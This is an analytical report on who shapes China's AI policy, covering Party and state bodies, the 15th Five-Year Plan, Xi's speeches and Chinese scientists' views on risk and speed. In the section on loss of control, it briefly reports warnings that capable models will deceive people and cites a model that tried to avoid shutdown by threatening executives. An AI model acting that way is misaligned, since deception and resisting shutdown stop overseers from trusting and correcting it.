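# Who influences China's AI policy: expert views and Communist Party leadership priorities

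## How AI policy is made in China

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and the state's ministries, legislature and local governments turn that direction into plans, rules and spending. Many computer scientists, law professors, think-tank researchers and company executives advise on the policy or comment on it. Some of the most prominent have publicly warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Party leaders also speak of risk, but they have pressed officials and companies to develop and adopt AI faster. It is hard to tell how much the advisers influence the leaders, because the important meetings are private and the published summaries rarely show who persuaded whom.

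### The Party and the state

China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the same people sit at the top of both. Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Party and president of the state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts* (2021), the most senior decision-making body is the Standing Committee of the Party's Political Bureau (Politburo), which had seven members in 2021, followed by the full Politburo, which had 25. A public Party database, which may be incomplete, listed 14 Standing Committee meetings in 2020. The committee has to cover all national business in little more than one meeting a month, so most of the detail of AI policy has to come from lower levels.

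The Party controls state bodies mainly through personnel and reporting lines. The head of each state institution also sits on the Party committee at the same level. Inside a ministry, a "leading Party members group" decides major questions, manages appointments and answers to the Party body that set it up. The Washington think tank CSIS describes a 2018 restructuring as a significant shift of authority from the State Council to the Party.

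The State Council is China's cabinet, and the premier runs it. The *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2018) gives it the power to issue administrative regulations, draw up the national plan and the budget, and change or revoke what a ministry has issued. Ministries make rules within their own fields. As Horsley (2018) points out in *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party*, the procedures for drafting both administrative regulations and ministry rules require officials to implement the Party's line, policies and decisions.

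The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, formally ranks above the State Council. It enacts laws, approves the plan and the budget, and can remove the premier. Its standing committee can strike down State Council regulations that conflict with a law. In practice, about a third of the deputies elected in 2018 were sitting senior Party and state officials, and the NPC, like every other state institution, has a Party cell inside it. The Politburo is drawn from the Central Committee, a Party body of roughly 200 voting members. According to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), the Central Committee said that year that Party committees should exercise leadership over lawmaking, people's congresses should play "a principal role", and government departments should provide support.

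The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is an advisory body that meets each March alongside the National People's Congress (NPC). The two meetings are known in China as the Two Sessions. The constitution mentions the CPPCC in its preamble but not in its chapter on state institutions. Unlike NPC deputies, CPPCC members have no constitutional power to introduce bills or put formal questions that ministries must answer. They can send written proposals to Party and state bodies and get a reply.

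The Five-Year Plan shows how these bodies work together. A law on development planning, in force since 12 March 2026, sets the order of the steps. Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) presents the final text alongside its three earlier drafts. The Central Committee first issues recommendations, and the State Council organises the drafting based on them. Its planning department must invite suggestions from the public and have specialists examine the major questions and write a report. The draft and the report then go to the Party centre and the State Council for review. After that, the draft goes to the NPC, where a committee studies it before the session and the full body votes. If the State Council later wants to amend the plan, it needs the Party centre's consent before the NPC's standing committee can consider the change. China Daily's *China adopts law on national development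 planning* (2026) summarises the same sequence. The sequence is older than the law. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the bill as a way of writing long-standing practice into statute.

Specialists contribute early, before the legislature does and while the text is still easy to change. Successive versions of the law also named more kinds of helpers. The April 2025 version mentioned research institutes and think tanks, the September version added universities, and the December version added industry associations. But specialists who take part must keep secret any state secrets and "work secrets" they learn. An outsider can be fairly sure that planners consulted someone but has no way of finding out what that person told them.

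Most of the binding rules on AI have come from ministries and agencies, without a vote in the NPC. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, worked backwards from the published rules to their origins. Sheehan, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, an essay based on a paper of July 2023, pictures a funnel with four layers:

1. An event in the world, such as a new technology, creates a problem.
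2. Xi's worldview and Party ideology define what kind of problem it is.
3. Scholars, journalists and companies argue over remedies.
4. The bureaucracies write the rule.

Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules happened in the last two. The lead agency was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It took its concerns to the Central Committee, drafted the rules once the committee had approved the topic, and then brought in other ministries as co-signatories.

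As far as Sheehan could tell, Xi had not managed the AI rules in detail, though he had done so with the crackdown on private tutoring. State media did not describe him as directing the rules, and many provisions could be traced to think tanks or academics. This finding dates from 2023 and covers rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. Sheehan deliberately left out policies meant to stimulate the industry, so evidence that scholars shaped a rule on labelling fake videos does not show that they influence how fast China builds AI.

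### Leadership and experts

"Leadership" here means Xi, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and the premier when he states agreed Party policy. "Experts" are the scientists, scholars, think-tank researchers and technology executives who advise or comment on policy but don't decide it. Officials such as vice-ministers and the CAC staff who draft rules belong to neither group, but they are usually the first people an expert has to convince.

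Experts and officials are hard to separate in practice because some people are both. Zhou Guangquan, for example, is a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University and deputy director of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which reviews draft laws before the legislature votes on them. When China Policy's *Two Sessions* collected views on the new planning law, it listed Zhou among its "planning experts" and gave only his NPC title. He praised the law as a way to turn the Party's propositions into the binding will of the state. He was probably speaking both as a scholar and as an official explaining a law that had passed through his own institution, and readers have no good way to tell the two roles apart. For people like Zhou, it is sensible to give both posts and ask which one gave them access to the text.

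### Which documents carry weight

The many kinds of Chinese AI policy document differ in political authority, but foreign commentary often quotes them interchangeably. The table ranks the main kinds from highest authority to lowest.

| Document | Who issues it | What it can prove about the leadership's view |
|---|---|---|
| Party plenum decision | The Central Committee in full session | The agreed line, usually in broad terms |
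| Five-Year Plan | The State Council drafts it from the Party's recommendations; the NPC approves it | Which goals the leadership has endorsed for five years, and what stands beside them |
| Government Work Report | The premier, to the NPC each March | What the leadership wants done this year |
| State Council opinion | The cabinet | That a goal has become an instruction to ministries and provinces |
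| Ministry rule | One or more ministries or agencies | What regulators intend to enforce, within limits the leadership accepts |
| Technical standard | A standards committee | How regulators expect firms to comply; very little about the leadership |
| State-media commentary | A newspaper, agency or broadcaster | Anything from the Party centre's position to a trial balloon, depending on outlet and byline |
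| A scholar's speech | The speaker | The speaker's own view, and perhaps that the subject is open for discussion |

A plenum decision has more political authority than anything below it, but it does not legally bind companies as a ministry rule does. Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg list the legal instruments in order of rank: laws from the NPC or its standing committee, administrative regulations from the State Council, and departmental rules from ministries. The slides also describe "governance by document", in which the Party and government guide policy by circulating documents, which is much faster than passing laws. State Council opinions fall into this category.

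The main problem with the documents at the top of the table is vagueness. The 2024 plenum passage on lawmaking commits the Party to "improve the legislative framework", which many different laws would satisfy. The Five-Year Plan has more content. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, WKO's English translation of the plan for 2026 to 2030, states at the start that the plan follows the Central Committee's recommendations. The planning law also requires ministries and local governments to keep their policies in line with the plan. The leadership has endorsed any goal that appears in the plan, but the plan has more than sixty chapters, so inclusion doesn't show how much the leadership cares about one goal compared with the others.

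Policy documents from lower-level bodies are more detailed but less closely tied to the leadership. After the CAC and other agencies issued their rules on generative AI in 2023, TC260, a standards body linked to the CAC, wrote security requirements that explained much more concretely how developers could comply. These requirements are important for companies, as a 2025 Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy notes, but their individual clauses don't necessarily represent the Politburo's views.

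Commentary needs the most careful reading. Analysts' rule of thumb, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?*, is that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the paper and therefore its sponsor, the Central Committee. A piece in the same paper under the pen name "Zhong Sheng" is only quasi-authoritative. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, the same words are a more ambiguous signal in *Global Times*, a more combative sister paper, than in *People's Daily*.

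Xi's speeches are hard to place in the table. Sheehan thinks no decision on AI will directly contradict a wish Xi has expressed, so Xi's words rank near the top as evidence of policy direction. But the public usually learns what he told a closed meeting from a readout, the official published summary, and officials choose what goes into it.

### The two meanings of anquan

Much of the argument over whether China's leaders worry about AI turns on one word. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese speakers do not have to choose. In a speech in 2018 Xi called on China to make AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable. An English translator can write either of these:

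- "Ensure that AI is **safe**, reliable and controllable."
- "Ensure that AI is **secure**, reliable and controllable."

Sheehan includes both versions, and both are correct. The first suggests an engineer's worry about accidents or about a system that people can no longer correct, while the second could reflect an official's concern about hackers, foreign suppliers or political subversion.

Context sometimes makes clear what *anquan* means. The CAC's rules require developers to file an *anquan* self-assessment for algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise society. The word clearly includes control over political content in those rules, but not in a lecture on runaway AI. Much official writing is more ambiguous, and a leader who calls for AI *anquan* may be concerned about loss of control over AI, political content, or a list of dangers that includes both.

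The word is also part of the standard formula *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), which English texts often translate as "balance development and security". "Balance" suggests that more of one means less of the other. The Chinese verb is closer to "plan as a whole", and officials can use it without admitting to any trade-off. The formula appears in Article 3 of the planning law, which does not mention AI, so its presence in an AI document shows very little about AI policy.

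Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law and a leading voice on AI regulation, titled an analysis of the 2023 rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The phrase is common in Party circles, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Someone who accepts this view can cite *anquan* (safety or security) as a reason to develop AI faster rather than more cautiously.

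### Four grades of evidence for influence

The evidence for claims that an expert influenced Chinese policy varies widely in quality, so this report sorts it into four grades, from strongest to weakest.

One kind of evidence that an expert influenced a policy is a documented role in drafting, where an official record or someone with direct knowledge places the expert among the people who wrote the text. Sheehan reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) often used scholars from think tanks under other ministries when it wrote its drafts. He singles out the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, for its close work with the CAC. A role in drafting doesn't prove influence, because a drafter may only be putting into legal language what officials have already decided.

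In an **acknowledged consultation**, the authorities publish a draft for comment or confirm that they asked for advice. This proves that those consulted had access, but proving that they had an effect requires comparing the text before and after. In April 2023, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that developers could hardly meet, including a requirement that all training data be true and accurate. Scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, and the search company Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July was softer and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, adopted many of the experts' suggestions.

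This is about the strongest evidence of the scholars' influence in the public record, but there is another possible explanation. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and ChatGPT had just shown that Chinese developers were behind. The same Carnegie history argues that the leadership was ready to give up some control to catch up. The leadership may already have been moving in the direction the scholars wanted, though that would not explain why particular clauses changed as they had proposed.

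One sign of influence is a phrase from an expert or company that later turns up in an official text. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a duller term for "deepfakes", and the CAC then used it in the title of its rules. This is strong evidence because the term was distinctive and Sheehan could trace its origin. Most shared phrases are much less distinctive and harder to trace. Experts who have called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since Xi's 2018 speech are repeating the leadership's words, so in their case the influence runs from the leadership to the experts.

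When a policy follows an expert's statement, the timing alone is weak evidence that the expert influenced it. The CAC and its partner ministries completed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, after years of preparation, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. If the regulators had taken two weeks longer, many people would have described the rules as a rapid response to ChatGPT.

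## What the leadership has asked for

China's leaders have published enough about AI since 2017 to establish their course fairly well, which makes it easier to tell whether experts have changed it. They have kept asking for more AI in more parts of the economy. They have also asked for *anquan* (safety or security), at greater length in recent years, but have seldom named the dangers they have in mind.

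### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to become the "premier global AI innovation center" by 2030, working on research, products and industry together, according to 中国经贸聚焦's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017). The planners wanted the AI industry to produce more than 400 billion yuan (then about $59 billion) a year by 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017).

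The plan also set governance targets, but officials regulated very little in its first years. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in their history for the Carnegie Endowment, attribute this to a belief that China was behind and needed to develop rapidly to stay competitive. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work, and the internet regulator, the CAC, played only a marginal role. The government steered its existing venture-capital funds towards AI, while provinces and cities offered subsidies to attract companies and researchers.

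The Politburo briefly mentioned AGI in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, no major national policy document used the term again until 2026. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* (2025), a set of short commentaries collected by Stanford University's DigiChina project, the independent researcher Kristy Loke describes the Politburo's message after ChatGPT as a call to balance AI development with governance. One mention is weak evidence of an AGI programme, but it does show that the leaders were aware of the idea three years before it entered a national plan.

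The most authoritative of these texts is the decision of the Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024, which set China's economic and social direction. Its notable line on AI calls for officials to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in Singer and Sheehan's translation, though *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", could equally be translated as "security". The line committed the Party to oversight but did not specify what officials should oversee. Some observers expected the government to set up a body for frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most capable models, but months passed without a clear sign of one.

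AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through industry, public services and government, began as little more than a slogan, mentioned briefly in Premier Li Qiang's 2024 Government Work Report. In 2025 Singer and Sheehan still called it a "policy meme". Officials could use it to raise money and attention, but it gave no ministry a specific job. The State Council then issued an opinion on it in August 2025. AI Safety in China summarises the logic as first securing the chips, computing power, software and data, then using AI to raise productivity across the economy.

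The best-known adoption target is to integrate AI into 90 per cent of China's economy by 2030, as described in a *South China Morning Post* report that The Star reprinted as *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*. Nobody could check a target in that form, because it might refer to firms, output or people using AI products. The Nation Thailand (2026) reports, from information released before a conference in July 2026, that AI adoption in major Chinese industries had already passed 80 per cent. If the two figures measured the same thing, China would have nearly met the target four years early. More likely, a firm can count as an adopter if it uses AI somewhere.

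### Xi's remarks in January 2026

By November 2025 the leadership was outlining its next Five-Year Plan, with AI as the "linchpin" of industrial modernisation, in the words of Caixin's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China’s Five-Year Plan* (2025). On 20 January 2026 Xi explained the planning agenda to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School in Beijing.

Press reports made AI sound like the speech's main subject. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reported that Xi called for faster progress in home-grown technology. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reported that he compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

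The version that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in April is much less emphatic. Xi's *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026) (a speech at a seminar for leading provincial and ministerial officials) does not contain the phrase "epoch-making". Xi gives two examples of changing conditions, AI and China's shrinking population. He says AI has brought new ways of producing, living, learning and working, but also "some latent hazards" (一些潜在隐患). He asks officials to use the opportunities for development and to govern the risks.

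It isn't clear why the versions differ. Trivium China, a consultancy, noted on 26 January that the state news agency Xinhua had disclosed more about the session two days earlier, including that the balance between AI development and security risks had featured prominently. Xi may have said more than *Qiushi* printed, or the press may have combined separate remarks. Either way, the sentence about opportunities and hazards appears in the Party's own publication, while "epoch-making" comes from news reports.

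*Qiushi*'s text also presents AI as part of a larger programme. Xi calls advanced manufacturing the backbone of a modern industrial system, and Trivium China's *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026) treats that as the point of the speech. Xi also warned officials against rushing into new industries all at once, so his support for AI came with some worry about waste.

Ten days later the Politburo met to study "future industries". According to the readout in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi wanted China to seize "the high ground in science, technology, and industry" and wanted regulators to guard against the risks without stifling the new industries. On 11 February Li Qiang held a study session on AI for the cabinet, where he called for "large-scale and commercial applications", better coordination of data, computing power and electricity,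 and stronger governance, according to China's State Council.

### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The plan for 2026 to 2030, which went to the NPC in March, treats AI mainly as something for people to use. In WKO's translation, Chapter 12 covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and Chapter 13 covers AI Plus, with tasks in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. Planners want AI to help regulate the power grid, assist diagnosis in local clinics and do dangerous work through robots. They also want to lower the cost of computing for small and medium-sized companies.

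The 15th Five-Year Plan's reference to AGI is half a sentence in Chapter 12. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and several other technologies, the plan adds "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. According to AI Safety in China, "exploring pathways" implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one method.

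The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, prefers that sense. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), she argues that "general" describes the range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually concern human-like intelligence. She has a point, but the plan's next sentence refers to "general-purpose large language models" as products that companies already develop. It would be odd to explore pathways towards something that already exists, so the planners probably meant a more capable system, even if not quite what OpenAI means by AGI.

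Costigan also thinks this phrase is as close as the plan gets to AGI. Another possible reference is in the list of frontier science projects, where the planners propose, under brain science, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (WKO's translation). "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", but the entry has no budget or date and comes at the end of a list about brain research, so it is weak evidence of a national race to AGI.

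The largest figure attached to the plan is a projection that AI-related output will exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's planning ministry, cited it at a press conference during the Two Sessions, AI Safety in China reports. The Nation Thailand puts China's AI-related industries at more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025, with expected growth of over 30% in 2026. Growth of 30% a year would bring 1 trillion to about 3.7 trillion by 2030, and reaching 10 trillion would take about 58% a year. Either the planners expect growth to speed up enormously or, more plausibly, the projection includes a lot of ordinary industry that uses AI.

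The *anquan* provisions are mostly in Chapter 14. The planners want to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, and to define the liabilities of developers, operators and users. They also want risk management throughout an AI system's life, with "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Those three measures closely follow what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025, so the leadership had kept the idea for about ten months. The planners do not specify in this passage which agency would declare an emergency or what would count as one.

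It names only three harms: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Loss of control is not among them. An emergency-response system could in principle deal with an AI system that people can no longer stop, but officials could also build one to handle cyberattacks or mass fraud. Elsewhere, the plan lists interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, as an AI research priority. Safety researchers want this work, but engineers also have commercial reasons to want it.

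Some of the plan's wording on security is about using AI to keep order, by helping the state with "monitoring and early warning, command and decision-making". The plan also asks for "orderly" construction of computing infrastructure. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at Trivium China, interprets that in the DigiChina forum as an attempt to stop local officials wasting money on data centres. Neither passage is about making AI safer, and neither is evidence that the leadership fears losing control of it.

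In the same forum, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, says the plan applies "trigger-based regulation" to emerging industries, including robots with AI, under which regulators let innovation proceed and step in quickly once concrete risks emerge. This method suits deepfakes, which do visible damage that officials can respond to, but it is a poor fit for loss of control, because the people who warn about that risk fear that by the first serious case it could be too late to correct the problem.

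The previous plan makes a useful baseline:

| | 14th Plan (2021–25) | 15th Plan (2026–30) |
|---|---|---|
| Main role of AI | A frontier research field | A means of raising productivity throughout the economy |
| AGI | No mention | A call for "exploring pathways" |
| *Anquan* in AI | A brief reference to innovation in AI safety technology | Provisions in several chapters, including emergency response |
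| AI and jobs | Not a distinct theme | Monitoring of the labour market, retraining and help for workers |

Word counts give the same impression. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and 6 in the old one. The *South China Morning Post* also found 52 in the new plan but 11 in the old one, while AI Safety in China examined "all 30 mentions" in the new one. The counts presumably differ because they were based on different search terms, so the exact ratio means little.

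Several things besides expert advice could explain the change. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in the DigiChina forum that officials drafted the 14th Plan before generative AI took off and before the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports. Almost any planner would have given AI more space in 2025 than in 2020.

### The Work Report and the Shanghai speech

The 2026 Government Work Report is a better guide to what the leadership wanted in the near term. In it, Li Qiang called for faster adoption of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, promised support for open-source communities, and stressed the need for huge computing clusters. A *China Daily* article republished by the World Internet Conference (2026) highlighted a goal absent from earlier reports, to create "new forms of smart economy". Li did not mention AGI, but he called for "improving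 AI governance", which according to AI Safety in China was the first reference to AI governance in any Government Work Report.

Xi was more direct about control in July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he stressed the need to always keep AI under human control. He also asked how humans can get along with thinking machines, according to Yicai's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). The Nation Thailand reports that he compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider and called for risk assessments, early warning and emergency response. Of the leadership texts covered here, this speech comes closest to the scientists' worry about loss of control.

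Xi also used the speech to address foreigners. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and promoted a new international AI organisation that 29 countries had joined. Under the same heading on *anquan* as human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, note that this is a standing Chinese objection. It fits Beijing's complaints about restrictions on technology exports to China.

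The speech also contains a practical tension between open-source AI and human control. Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, found Xi's renewed commitment to open-source AI notable. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the company cannot recall it. Xi may see open source mainly as a way to cut costs and win partners abroad. But a government that put human control of the most capable systems first would have to say which models are too dangerous to publish, and the published accounts of the speech contain no such limit.

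### Faster adoption or a race to AGI?

"Acceleration" can mean getting AI into factories, clinics and offices sooner, or reaching AGI sooner. A government can pursue both, though they compete for some of the same chips and engineers. An expert who fears loss of control may object to reaching AGI sooner but not to an AI system that reads X-rays in a rural clinic.

Loke thinks China's leaders want adoption, believing that China can beat the United States by using AI widely and seeing AGI as elusive. As evidence, she points to the government's response to ChatGPT, when it worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data instead of putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. The 2026 texts fit her view well. The Work Report mentions agents and open source but not AGI, and the Five-Year Plan makes "high-value application scenarios" the drivers of model deployment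 and improvement.

The planners also ordered feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which complicates Loke's view. A company could use such a cluster to train the most advanced models or to answer requests from millions of users of existing ones. The plan does not make clear which use the leaders care about more.

Triolo described the same 2025 Politburo session in more combative terms, concluding that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy". He thought the leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat and worried that the United States wanted to reach AGI first and use it against China.

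The Five-Year Plan contains plenty of competitive language to support him. Chorzempa found military metaphors in it, such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and repeated calls to "accelerate" AI's development and spread. The planners also authorise "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. But a country can compete fiercely in AI without competing for AGI. The plan's clearest statement of what China hopes to win is "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", which is close to what Loke describes. Triolo's own comment on the plan in DigiChina's 2026 forum is mostly about industrial transformation and rapid deployment.

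So Loke and Triolo disagree less than they appear to. China's leaders treat AI as a contest with the United States, and their published goals for that contest mainly concern chips, self-reliance and industrial use. None of the texts discussed here includes a date for AGI or a claim that the first country to build it will win. These texts are evidence only of declared priorities, because a secret programme would not appear in a public plan.

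In 2025, Costigan argued in DigiChina's collection that Chinese policymakers appeared "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. She was responding to a common assumption that the Party would never allow a superhuman system it might not control. The Five-Year Plan supports the first part of her claim, since the planners put their support for AGI in writing. In 2026 she added that AGI was important enough to include in the five-year document but not urgent enough for the one-year document, which seems right.

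The sentence on general AI does not make the exploration conditional on safety, and Chapter 14 applies to AI as a whole. Xi came closest to setting such a condition four months later, when he spoke in Shanghai about human control, but there are no instructions to AGI developers in the published accounts of that speech.

On balance, the texts suggest that faster adoption is the main policy and that the leadership wants to keep AGI open as a research option. Schaefer similarly wrote in a 2026 newsletter that Beijing was putting AI's long-term development ahead of racing to build the most advanced model. The distinction between adoption and pursuing AGI may not last, because a government that wants agents to do more of the country's work will want more capable agents, and its companies may get closer to AGI by building them.

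### Policy between control and growth

The texts show what the leaders asked for but not why they regulate AI strictly at some times and loosely at others. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leaders relax control and use technology to drive growth when they feel that China is technologically vulnerable, then reassert control when they feel strong. A strong economy also favors stricter rules, because it seems better able to withstand them.

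Their example of tightening is the period from 2020 to late 2022. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. The CAC issued rules on recommendation algorithms, effective March 2022, that required platforms to promote "positive energy" and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Its deep synthesis rules required labels on AI-generated media. Regulators mainly wanted to protect the Party's control over information and were little concerned about loss of control over AI.

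ChatGPT and a weak economy led China's leaders to reconsider their approach to AI, as did the American export controls of October 2022, which seemed to threaten China's supply of advanced chips. In 2023 the CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI. The government also put off plans for a comprehensive AI law. The order of signatures on the final generative AI rules, a rough measure of influence in the Chinese system, showed a shift in the bureaucracy too. The NDRC, whose job is economic growth, signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

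The account fits these two episodes well, but it rests on very few episodes. The timing is also not an exact fit, because the deep synthesis rules took effect only in January 2023, after the period of tightening had ended. They had been in preparation for years, so they may reflect officials' priorities when work on them began.

Since early 2025 the two pressures have pulled in opposite directions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, which restored the leaders' confidence, while venture-capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of that year. Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know which pressure would have more influence. The 2026 documents include both plans for faster adoption and more mechanisms for control, as one would expect if the leaders had not chosen between the two.

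If Singer and Sheehan are right, the leaders' mood affects which advice they will take. Scholars who wanted looser rules in 2023 made their case when the leadership badly needed growth. Those who want stricter controls on advanced AI in 2026 have to persuade a leadership that is more confident but still depends on AI to help a weak economy.

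## What Chinese experts say about AI risk and speed

Only some of China's experts want stricter controls on advanced AI. Others want the country to develop or adopt AI faster, doubt that the current technology deserves so much money, or worry mostly about jobs. Several of the best-known scientists hold two of these views at once, so it is misleading to describe China's scientists as a cautious group at odds with an impatient Party.

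### Loss of control and extinction

Interest in AI safety in China began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Senior Chinese researchers attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which helped make AI safety a legitimate policy issue.

Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI, is the most eminent of them. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that he warned in June 2025 that once large models became intelligent enough, they would deceive people. MIRI is an American research and advocacy group that chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025)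 reports that Yao gave the example of a model that had tried to avoid a shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives. Deception is a serious problem for control because engineers judge a model largely by how it behaves in tests.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He argues that nobody has given a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people, any practical reason to protect humans, and that finding one could take decades. In April 2026 he told a panel hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders that there was still no practical way to keep such a system safe enough. According to Tsinghua University, Zeng and the other panellists agreed that loss of control was a plausible outcome and not distant science fiction.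 The panel also included Xue Lan, a policy scholar who heads a national expert committee on AI governance.

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, has been writing about the subject for longer than most. In 2015 he wrote about a machine "superbrain", according to Karson Elmgren's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Huang expected machines to overtake people because they could copy the brain's functions, run on faster hardware, work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He hoped such a mind would be less petty than a human one, but admitted it was too early to know whether people would meet "angels or devils".

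In 2021 Huang and six colleagues wrote one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Elmgren finds this list similar to Western ones but the proposed remedies confused. For example, Huang's team proposed evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but one paragraph later described using them to recreate those values as extremely difficult.

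Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, a founder of AI research in China, thinks that intelligence and control conflict, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. He argued in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks that were still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

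These scientists agree more about the danger than the remedy. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. Zhang wants rigorous evaluation and supervision at every stage from research to use. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, as on a diagonal line on a graph. His rule would allow development at any speed as long as safety research kept up.

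### Falling behind

Experts who want faster development mostly make an economic case. Fu describes a group of "accelerationist advisors" who call AI a "new productive force" and expect it to help other industries grow. He names only Ji Mo, chief China economist at DBS Bank, who has said that AI's contribution to output could partly offset problems such as an ageing population. This is an argument for faster adoption, and it would hold even if nobody ever built AGI.

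There is also a security argument for developing AI quickly. Zhang Linghan claims that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. If falling behind in technology makes a country easier to threaten, then strict rules can also be dangerous. But Zhang was writing about rules for generative AI, and her argument is weaker for a system that its developers might be unable to control, because getting such a system first would not make China safer.

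Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who later joined the 2026 dispute over slowing AI, has pointed out that Chinese data makes up only 1.3% of the world's datasets for large models. Fu interprets the remark as a worry about foreign content that the Party can't censor. It could as easily be a complaint that Chinese developers lack training data, which would put Gao closer to the people who fear falling behind.

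Fu set out to describe the sceptics and gave their opponents a single paragraph, so the longer list of sceptics doesn't show that they outnumber the people who want to go faster.

### Doubts about language models and spending

Many Chinese scientists doubt that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can lead to AGI by themselves. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collects their statements. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the bluntest. He compares China's progress on these models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He says the models lack a cognitive architecture, causal reasoning and mathematical reasoning, and that adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) will not fix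 this.

Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, makes a more modest complaint. According to Fu, he says that people generalise from a few isolated successes without regard to context and end up promising too much. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the CAC, has said that large models are overhyped and still far from being real production tools. Sun is an official rather than an outside expert, so his remark shows that doubts about language models exist inside the agency that regulates them.

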